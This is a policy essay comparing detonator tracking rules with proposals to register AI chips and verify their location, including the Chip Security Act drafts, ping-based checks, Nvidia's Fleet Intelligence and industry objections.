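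The police had computer records before they had these authorisations. In Huainan, a city in Anhui province, they have used an information system for civil explosives since 2007. According to a notice from the city's police, 淮南市公安局 (2019), the offices with the system are the bureaus of two counties and five districts, plus two branches originally chosen because mines in their areas used a lot of explosives. The county and district bureaus approve purchases and transport. Firms in development zones, where the local police do not have the system, must apply to an office that does.

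Police supervision in China is therefore partly local, even though the industry guide directs firms to a shared online platform. The guide does not specify which officials can search the platform, so it is unclear whether one national office could look up the holder of any detonator in the country.

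## The case for a registry of AI chips

Manufacturers had to start printing codes on detonators before European firms could record who held each one. AI chips already come with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, according to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk. The article, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, proposed a registry that would store these numbers with the name of each chip's owner. The entry would be updated whenever the chip changed owners, and the registry would also cover damaged and retired chips.

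Supporters of a registry point out that chips are physical objects. The article quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2020 that making a chip takes materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". A company can copy a dataset or a trained model, but it has to buy chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced ones.

Even fewer companies sell high-end AI chips. According to a 2024 report by the research group Convergence Analysis, Nvidia and AMD together had more than 95% of the market. Most other designers kept their chips and rented out the computing power, so the government could register nearly every chip on sale by working with two or three companies. By contrast, the five largest detonator makers have only about 30% of their market. If the registry were also meant to show who could train the most capable models, Google and Amazon would have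 to list the chips they keep, but this would add only a few more companies.

Paperwork is also easier to justify for chips than for detonators, because chips cost far more. ATF estimates that a firm spends about $22 of staff time a year telling the fire authority about its explosives. If reporting a sale took as much work, the report would cost more than twice as much as a detonator but less than 1% of the price of a $3,000 chip.

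No government is known to have a full list of who holds AI chips. Officials see export licence applications, and Nvidia knows its direct customers, but neither can follow every resale. Outside researchers cannot fill the gap. Finding out who holds chips is harder than counting them, and even Epoch AI's count of Blackwell shipments fell well short of Nvidia's own.

This case is strongest for each chip's first entry in the registry, which one of a few large companies would make. Every later entry would depend on distributors and data centres, many of them abroad and some with something to hide.

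### What each owner would report

The Asterisk article describes its registry in a few sentences, but the details could be modelled on detonator law. For example, a server maker might sell a rack of 72 Nvidia chips to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells it to a data centre in Malaysia, with the required export licences for both sales.

Nvidia would make the first entry, listing the 72 serial numbers, the model and the first buyer. Indian detonator manufacturers similarly upload each day's barcodes to the regulator's server. Nvidia has the serial numbers, but no general rule requires it to give them to the government.

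The server maker would then link the 72 numbers to a single number for the rack. Later owners could log the whole rack with one scan, as a European storekeeper can with a full case of detonators. If every AI chip made in 2025 had shipped this way, selling each chip once would have produced about 125,000 reports instead of 9 million. Anyone who replaced a faulty chip would have to update the numbers linked to the rack.

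When a distributor sold a rack of AI chips to a data centre, it would report the sale to the registry and the data centre would confirm it. American detonator dealers log every sale, but they send ATF a report only if the buyer has a limited permit. Chip sellers keep ordinary business records, and officials usually learn of a resale only if it needs a licence. Without the data centre's confirmation, a dishonest distributor could name a buyer that knew nothing about the sale. Until the confirmation came, the registry would list the distributor as the holder, and officials could ask to see the chips. A smuggler could still set up a shell company to confirm the sale, so inspectors would have to visit some buyers.

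Detonator dealers also need a federal licence and must verify the buyer's permit before handing over any detonators. Chip distributors need permission for particular exports, but no general licence to operate. A registry could give them the lighter duty of checking that the buyer has an account and that the rack's serial numbers match its entry. Honest distributors might welcome the registry, because they could check whether a second-hand rack belonged to the person selling it.

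Under a registry, data centres would have to report missing chips. ATF requires explosives firms to report losses within 24 hours of discovering them, but data centres generally have no such duty. The owner of a stolen $43,000 chip already has good reason to call the police, so the rule would matter most for owners who had sold chips illegally and wanted to hide it. They would not report themselves, but a yearly stock count like the one ATF requires would force them to admit the shortage or lie about it in writing, which would give prosecutors evidence to use later.

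Chips differ most from detonators at the last step, disposal. A detonator destroys itself in use, and a British quarry then records the date. A chip may fail, be sent for repair or be resold years later, and no general rule requires anyone to tell the government. The easiest way to hide a smuggled chip would be to report it as scrap, much as a dishonest blaster reports a stolen detonator as used. But a scrapped chip, unlike a used detonator, can still be inspected. The registry could hold the data centre responsible for the chip until the manufacturer or a recycler confirmed receiving a dead chip with the right serial number.

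The Asterisk article describes a government agency as the most plausible operator of the registry, and lists an international agency, an industry association and an independent watchdog as alternatives. Officials would need a central list or regular reports from large holders to find out which companies hold 100,000 chips, because nobody would add up the totals if each firm only kept its own records, as explosives firms do in Europe.

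Even a complete registry would list the owners of chips but not the people using them. The article therefore proposes that companies with many chips also register their training runs in advance, describing the model and the safety measures. According to the article, however, checking these declarations without exposing company secrets is still partly a research problem. In the meantime, data centres could report very large training runs and verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

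### Sales between two foreign firms

The sale from Singapore to Malaysia would be the hardest for an American registry to cover, because the buyer and seller may both have no presence in the United States.

Convergence looked for precedents in two sets of American rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations govern exports of weapons and military technology. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign factories make using American technology. Convergence found that the government already requires American organisations to report transfers of some sensitive goods, but found no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a transfer between themselves.

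Convergence thought the government could create a registry by greatly expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A company that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers, including suppliers of AI chips. Convergence expected this approach to anger allies worried about American overreach and surveillance.

The gap in precedent matters less for some sales than it did in 2024. American export law covers re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and the November 2026 rule also covers some later holders. A foreign company that needs an American licence to resell a chip already has to tell the American government about the sale. A reporting rule would be new mainly for companies whose sales need no licence, which also have the best reason to object.

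Convergence was less successful at predicting who would act. It thought the president could order a registry but Congress was too gridlocked to pass one. It also expected a policy based on registration and transfer reports, without on-chip security features, which it considered hard to build and probably possible to bypass. Since then, the Trump administration has loosened several chip controls, and Congress has taken up a bill that would require technical or physical checks and leave record-keeping optional.

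### The Chip Security Act

The first version of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before it was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties.

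The bill suggested that better detection of smuggling could lead to more flexible export controls and to larger, faster shipments for America's partners. That might soften the reaction Convergence feared, although the bill did not promise any particular country easier access.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in a press release that if America exports AI chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered a third version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

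| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the checks must establish | Where the chip is | Whether it has gone illegally to a country of concern | Whether it has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Optional |
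| Stronger mechanisms later | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |
| Commerce's record of locations and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The later versions set a lower standard for the checks. An exporter might only have to show that a chip had not reached China or another country of concern, even if it could not say which building in Malaysia the chip was in. That would help enforce export controls but would not keep a list of holders up to date. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described a similarly modest aim at a hearing on 3 December. Faisal reports that she wanted exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to".

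The June text lists four ways to comply:

- Someone audits or counts the chips periodically at the approved site.
- An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable attests that all the chips are accounted for.
- The chips use ping-based location verification.
- The exporter uses another method, or a combination, that Commerce accepts as strong evidence against diversion.

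Newsroom America describes pings as the toughest of the named options. The attestation option is stricter than it sounds, at least for American companies. They must certify, in a way Commerce can verify, that they have continuous and secure control over the chips, including during repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept Microsoft's attestation for a data centre Microsoft runs itself but require pings from a little-known reseller in the same country.

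Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the March version requires only "periodic" inspections. If a data centre knows when inspectors are coming, it can borrow chips to replace missing ones or move chips it should not have. Rehman would add random or very short-notice visits to the scheduled ones. The wording allows Commerce to require these visits but does not oblige it to.

The versions also differ on who must report a problem, and when. The May 2025 bill required companies with an export licence or other authorisation to report promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with. Like ATF's theft rule, this required nothing of a company that had not noticed a problem. The March version requires a report if the checks fail to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for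 repairs. A chip that simply stopped responding could therefore trigger a report. This is much better for catching smugglers, because they rarely reveal that they have diverted a chip. But the March version does not specify who must report, and the June version lets Commerce decide whether to require reports at all.

If the Act becomes law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the first checks. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because the March version allows two years to study them and two more to impose them. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. If so, the pressure had an effect by August 2025, when an amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) already allowed a year for the first checks.

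Convergence had warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked the money to enforce a registry without help. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. That is about the price of 280 Nvidia B300 chips. The estimate excludes spending by exporters and data centres.

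### How much of a registry the Act would create

All three versions let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, but none requires it to. If Commerce used this power fully, it would have a registry of exported chips, and an official who found a smuggled chip could look up its last recorded user. If Commerce kept no such record, companies would still have to carry out checks, but the government might have no list to compare the results with.

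The June amendment lets Commerce demand information for the record from more parties. The May 2025 bill covered only companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The amendment covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips, or in transferring them under a licence. On its face, that includes the distributor in Singapore and perhaps the security firm at the data centre in Malaysia. The amendment would provide much of the legal authority that Convergence found missing, although Commerce might still have to threaten a foreign company's future supply to get an answer.

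The same amendment limits what the Act would require. It does not direct Commerce to:

- apply the rules to chips inside the United States
- require changes to a chip's hardware
- require features that could restrict how a chip works, such as a kill switch
- impose duties on factories that make chips to other companies' designs

Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and that its other export powers had not solved the problem. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

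The rules would not cover domestic chips, so the record would include the four biggest owners' foreign data centres but not their domestic ones. It therefore could not serve as a list of who could train the most capable models.

Nvidia may end up with a better list of AI chips than the government does. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. This would cover only Nvidia's chips and only some of its customers. But the Commerce Department could fill much of its own record by asking Nvidia for data, roughly as European police use a detonator factory's records.

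Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because it would help with current enforcement and could later help countries verify a treaty on AI. No such treaty exists. The enforcement argument is stronger, because an inspector who counts the chips at a data centre needs to know how many there should be.

Congress may settle the question soon. In July 2026, lawmakers were preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to include them, and Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. But as of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text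 for fiscal 2027, and they could still change which reports and records it requires.

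## The case for checking where chips are

A registry depends on people to update it, and a smuggler has a reason not to. Supporters of location verification would therefore rely less on records and more on checking the chips directly. Police cannot contact a missing detonator, and even an electronic one communicates only with a blasting controller. An AI chip normally works in a networked server, so it can reply to a signal from another country and prove which chip it is. The sender can also use the reply time to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance.

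Existing ways of detecting chip smuggling miss a lot. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who said that the Bureau of Industry and Security looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. Indictments and journalists have revealed just over ten smuggling schemes, which give only a minimum for the total.

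### Keys instead of labels

A 2026 American indictment illustrates why a matching serial number does not prove that a server is where it is supposed to be. Prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection. An inspector who only compared the stickers with a registry could have concluded that every server was still there.

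High-end AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, a long number that is different in every chip and is supposed to never leave it. To check a chip's identity, a server sends it a random number, called a challenge. The chip uses its key to calculate a signature for that number, and the server checks the signature against a matching public key. Someone who records the exchange cannot reuse the signature, because the next challenge will be a different number.

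Anyone who can read the sticker on a server or the code on a European detonator can copy it. A chip with a secret key can prove its identity by signing its replies. Nobody can work out the key from those replies, and a replica server doesn't have it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could use serial numbers for a quick first check and then have powered-on chips confirm their identity cryptographically.

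A smuggler who has the chip might still be able to extract its key. If the smuggler copied it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer could reply promptly on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose avoiding this problem by identifying each chip from characteristics of its hardware, and their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure AI hardware, instead recommends better physical protection for the key. Either approach would make location checks more trustworthy.

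### Timing the reply

Suppose a data centre reports that one of its chips is in Kuala Lumpur, and Nvidia runs a trusted server, or landmark, in Singapore, about 300 km away. Ping-based location verification would then have four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and replies.
3. The landmark stops the timer and verifies the signature.
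4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

For the last step, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the formula D = 200 × T, where D is the maximum distance in kilometres and T is the one-way time in milliseconds. Light travels 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond.

If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the one-way time is 3 milliseconds and the chip is at most 600 km from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a signal would need almost 20 milliseconds to get there and back by fibre. A computer in Kuala Lumpur couldn't answer in place of a chip in Hainan, because without the secret key it would have to forward the challenge to Hainan and wait for the signature.

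Radio signals can travel faster than light does in fibre, but nothing can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the chip could be up to 900 km away, which still rules out Hainan.

After this check, the chip could still be in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra instead of Kuala Lumpur. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that timings from more landmarks would narrow down the location. Each timing places the chip within a circle around a landmark, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. But showing that a chip is outside China may be enough for the later versions of the Chip Security Act.

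A slow reply is harder to interpret. If the chip took 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 4,000 km from Singapore, a range that includes Shanghai. The chip might have gone to China, or it might be in Kuala Lumpur with a congested or roundabout connection. Signals often take indirect routes. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. According to the formula, a chip with that delay could be anywhere on Earth.

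IAPS tested the stricter limit on real timing data and thought chips that are where their owners say they are might fail to prove their location more than half the time. The remedy is to put landmarks close to the chips. IAPS thought several landmarks each would probably be enough for North America and Western Europe, which are far from China. In East Asia, it expected to need one landmark for each major city or small region.

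Satellite positioning is far more precise, sometimes to within 3 metres, but it is poorly suited to locating chips. Metal and electrical interference in data centres can block the signals. The chip would also have to report its own position, and IAPS cites researchers who built equipment for about $200 that fakes GPS signals.

### Cheating the timer

A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look as if it might be farther away. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an unusually large area of possible locations would itself be suspicious. IAPS recommends failing any chip that takes longer than a fixed limit to reply.

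Delays work better against a system that tries to estimate a chip's exact position. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which researchers shifted the apparent position of a target by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Delays also work better near a border. The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, in Russia, so a slightly slow reply could have come from either city.

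The smuggler could also speed up the connection by leasing dark fibre, which is unused cable that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. With such a line, a smuggled chip would pass a location check that assumes ordinary internet speeds. A check that assumes every signal travels at the speed of light would catch it, but many chips that had not been smuggled would also fail.

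An attacker could also hack the landmarks. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted a target's apparent location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give better measurements of chips near its border, but the Chinese government could tamper with those landmarks.

A government or a rich company could carry out these attacks, but most smugglers would find it easier to look for chips without location checks. IAPS makes a similar argument and compares the checks to spam filters, which are useful even though some spam gets through. The checks would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' firmware, their built-in software, would cost under $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, about the price of 60 to 290 Nvidia B300 chips. These figures are rough, since IAPS estimated less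 than $1 million for the whole system over several years.

### When location is not enough

Ping-based verification starts only when someone installs a chip and connects it to a network, so it would not detect a diversion during shipping until the chip failed to appear. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. However, a smuggler can throw a tracking device away with the packaging.

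A smuggler could also keep a chip offline after installing it. The chip would then be harder to rent out over the internet, but it could still train a model inside a closed data centre. The missing replies would raise suspicion only if somebody knew to expect them. Location checks therefore still need a list of chips with a contact for each one, which is much of what a registry would provide. Avellar and Grunewald favour a central registry partly for this reason.

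Some honest owners also keep chips offline for security. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points out that the Act would let them use on-site audits instead. This exception is reasonable, but smugglers would want to claim it too, so Commerce would need to inspect those sites more carefully than the rest.

Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip or what they are doing with it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The export rule of November 2026 is partly about this kind of remote use, and location checks would do almost nothing to enforce it. Avellar and Grunewald propose separate checks on buyers' identities and audits of how much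 computing power cloud companies provide to each customer.

### CSET's comparison of methods

In the report *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of location check. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The fifth kind, geolocation, included three techniques.

| Method | How it works | Met all four criteria? |
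|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site and checks the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The holder sends in chips for checking | No |
| Video inspection | The holder shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software helps keep track of the chips | No |
| Geolocation: satellite | Satellite signals show the position | No |
| Geolocation: network | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
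| Geolocation: ping | Timed replies limit the distance | Yes |

None of the methods that failed were secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe some ways to cheat. For example, a data centre could use AI to generate a fake live video, although an inspector could make this harder by giving the staff unexpected instructions.

Avellar and Grunewald think more highly of mail-in inspections, and rate their effectiveness as high, the same as physical inspections and pings. They propose that officials pick random serial numbers and give the holders 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or another approved office. This would disrupt data centres less than it might seem, because staff already remove chips that develop faults. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, they replaced about 0.45% a year for this reason.

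CSET's stricter view seems right if the office checks only the label. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a holder could put the requested serial number on another chip. Embassy staff would catch this if they powered up the chip and checked its key, but they would need suitable equipment and training. A two-day deadline might also give a smuggler time to fly the real chip back from China.

CSET then compared the costs of the two methods that passed. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what the checks would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect in each one. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

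This result is less surprising than the number of scenarios might suggest, because inspectors have to travel to each data centre, while another ping costs almost nothing once the landmarks are running. The measure also gives more weight to detecting violations than to proving them. A missing reply may indicate a problem, but investigators may need to visit the site to prove that anyone broke the law. Feldgoise therefore called physical inspections a useful supplement to pings, especially for following up on suspicious results.

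CSET did not claim that either method would stop smuggling. Feldgoise said that ping-based verification has serious limitations. He expected location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. Researchers also do not know how many chips smugglers have diverted, so it is hard to say what share the checks would catch.

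CSET recommends that the Bureau initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. The Chip Security Act is more permissive because it would also allow attestations, which were not among the five kinds of check CSET reviewed.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could help check where chips are. It previewed the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres monitor their chips and keep them running. The software reports temperature, power use and performance, among other things. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*, customers install it themselves, and it sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia emphasised that it contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

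Nvidia described the service more fully in May 2026, by which time it was calling it Fleet Intelligence. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the software can show a customer all its chips around the world, warn of failing parts and use cryptography to check that nobody has altered the firmware. Nvidia provides it free.

Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether this could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reports. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the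 requirements. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

Other evidence supports Foster on the basic technology. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a simple working version of location checks for Nvidia's H100 chips. They also report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing checks that time chips' replies to its servers. This makes it hard to argue that location checks cannot work at all, though it does not prove that they would withstand a determined smuggler.

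Nvidia changed its position when it announced its November requirement for cloud companies abroad. It now says its Fleet Intelligence software will help combat smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

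Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, or about 1% of the number the industry made in 2025. Smugglers may have taken more than four times as many into China in two years. The new requirement should increase coverage, but a buyer that plans to resell its chips illegally is unlikely to install the software unless Nvidia checks. Nvidia could compare its sales records with the chips in Fleet Intelligence and ask customers about any that are missing. It could also refuse to sell more chips to a customer that did not answer.

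Some sellers may welcome the software if it gets them export licences faster. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt it for that reason. He was less happy about the new licensing rules, which have added another round of checks for customers that had already passed screening.

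### Remote permission

If American officials found a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, they could investigate the seller but probably could not seize the chip. Some researchers have therefore considered chips that need remote permission to keep working. IAPS describes "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained the problem. The chip would then be less useful for training large models, which requires many chips to exchange data quickly.

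A government or manufacturer could also issue operating licences that expire. For example, a chip might need a new authorisation code every month and stop working without one. This would solve two problems that pings cannot, as long as nobody could forge the codes or disable the check. A smuggler would gain little by keeping a chip offline, and a chip in a crate would lose its value if the smuggler could not get a code for it after delivery.

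China's electronic detonators already depend on authorisations that expire, but a blasting crew may lose only a day's work if one lapses. If AI chips needed similar authorisations, a mistake at any renewal could stop thousands of them at once, and a company could lose the use of a data centre worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

False alarms would therefore matter much more under region locking than they do for pings alone. If a chip in a permitted location replied too slowly under the Chip Security Act, its owner might have to answer questions or allow an inspection. Under region locking, the same slow reply could shut the chip down. A test that such chips might fail half the time could still generate useful leads, but it would be far too unreliable for deciding which chips may run.

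The Act's supporters have tried to keep location checks separate from this idea. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* agrees, calling these features vulnerabilities. The group says the Act explicitly forbids them, but that claim overstates the passage it quotes. The passage says that nobody may read the Act as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing restricts what a chip can do according to where it is, so the passage covers region locking too. But the passage only prevents the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand such features. Nvidia could still add them voluntarily, and Congress could require them in a later law.

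## The case against mandatory chip tracking

Nvidia already helps some customers locate their chips, so its objection is mainly to controls it doesn't choose. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia defended optional software that customers control and attacked hardware that would let someone else switch off a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) opposes the Chip Security Act outright. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer said members were committed to following export controls but could not support "blanket mandates".

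However, some companies in the industry signed a letter backing the Act in June 2026, NBC News reported. One was GeoComply, which sells location-checking services and so has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### An untested requirement

The Association calls the tracking requirements untested. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the practical problems as of 2025. Nobody had built the worldwide network of trusted servers that ping-based checks would need. Large cloud companies also rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that fails to reply may be switched off. If a data centre keeps 500 spare chips in a storeroom, none of them will answer a ping, and the owner will have to account for them some other way.

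CSIS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to review the technology before Congress required it. CSIS also warned that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. This delay matters less if tracking requires only a software update, as CAIS Action Fund says.

Supporters point to the working prototype on Nvidia's H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the Act, a small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software. CAIS Action Fund calls the demand for proof at global scale a Catch-22, because companies can't provide that proof until someone deploys the checks globally.

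The prototype makes it hard to defend the claim that chip tracking is infeasible, but it ran on a chip whose owner wanted it to work. A trial on a few thousand exported chips, with a team hired to try to evade the tracking, would resolve more of the dispute than further letters would.

Nvidia's staff may never have thought the checks were infeasible. Bill Foster, the Act's Democratic co-sponsor, described his private talks with them in an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. He said that when technical safeguards came up, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. He also said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

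Foster wants the Act to pass, and his is the only account of those conversations. The remark might have referred only to a rough check of which country a chip is in. But his account fits what Nvidia has done since. In 2025 PC Gamer reported that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its hardware after selling it. By that December Nvidia was previewing Fleet Intelligence, and 18 days after Foster's interview appeared, it announced the new requirement for cloud companies abroad.

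### How much smuggling there is

Tracking is also harder to justify if few chips go missing. In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", which it described as very small compared with the computing power China already has (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026).

That statement depends on what investigators have found, and if detection is poor, they will find little smuggling however much there is. One estimate puts the total smuggled in 2024 and 2025 above 450,000 chips. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. Two House committees interviewed Huang for 11 hours on 1 December 2026, and Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China,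 according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

Many opponents accept that smuggling is a problem but favor other remedies. Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist writing in Tech Policy Press, expects honest companies to bear most of the cost of tracking while smugglers keep using shell companies and resellers. He favors vetting customers more carefully and watching resellers more closely. CSIS would give the Bureau of Industry and Security more investigators, including some stationed abroad, and reward companies that volunteer for checks.

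The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips, gives some support to both sides. Investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. Gioino reports that Nvidia says it never received a formal warning. If officials had suspected Megaspeed earlier, they could have prevented some sales by sending Nvidia a warning letter, without tracking any chips. But a letter would not have helped them locate the chips Megaspeed already had. More investigators would help find those chips, and they would find more with a list of chips that had stopped responding.

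### A new way in for hackers

Nvidia argues that any control built into a chip for the government is also a target for criminals. In a blog post, it compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys to read them. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system, and the government eventually abandoned it.

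Hoefer extends the argument to location checks, saying that attackers might fake a chip's location or use the tracking system to find sensitive sites. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that the required features could compromise the systems the chips power, both in America and in allied countries.

CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper Chip gave the government access to private messages, whereas a ping reveals only a chip's location to within about 50 miles. The check would use channels already used to verify chips' identity and settings, and it could not turn a chip off. Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not compromise security, according to The Decoder.

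This is a good answer to the Clipper comparison, but any software that replies to outside signals can have bugs. The added risk would be small for a commercial data centre that already sends Nvidia its temperature and power readings, but large for a military site with no outside connection, which should choose on-site audits instead.

Opponents have better grounds for worrying about what comes after the Chip Security Act. Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it. He had described a similar plan to Reuters in 2025, in which unlicensed chips would not start up. Congress could pass the Act and reject Foster's next bill, but when supporters promise that nobody wants a kill switch, Nvidia can reply that Foster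 wants something very close to one.

### Foreign buyers

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, argues that a tracking law would drive away the customers America most wants to keep. In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published by Dataquest, he predicts that Chinese companies would market their chips as "tracking-free". Flynn calls allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded but thinks they reduce sales anyway. TechNet, another trade group, adds that many countries have strict laws on who may access data inside their borders, and that their governments may object to remote checks on data centres there.

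China has already reacted to the proposal. In July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. They cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia could track and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

Beijing's behavior is a poor guide to how other buyers would react, however, because it wants Chinese companies to switch to Chinese chips anyway. For friendly countries, CSIS cites the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying it, partly because they worry about American control through its software. But cost was another reason, and a country that depends on a fighter jet in wartime has more to fear from foreign control than a company renting out chips in Malaysia.

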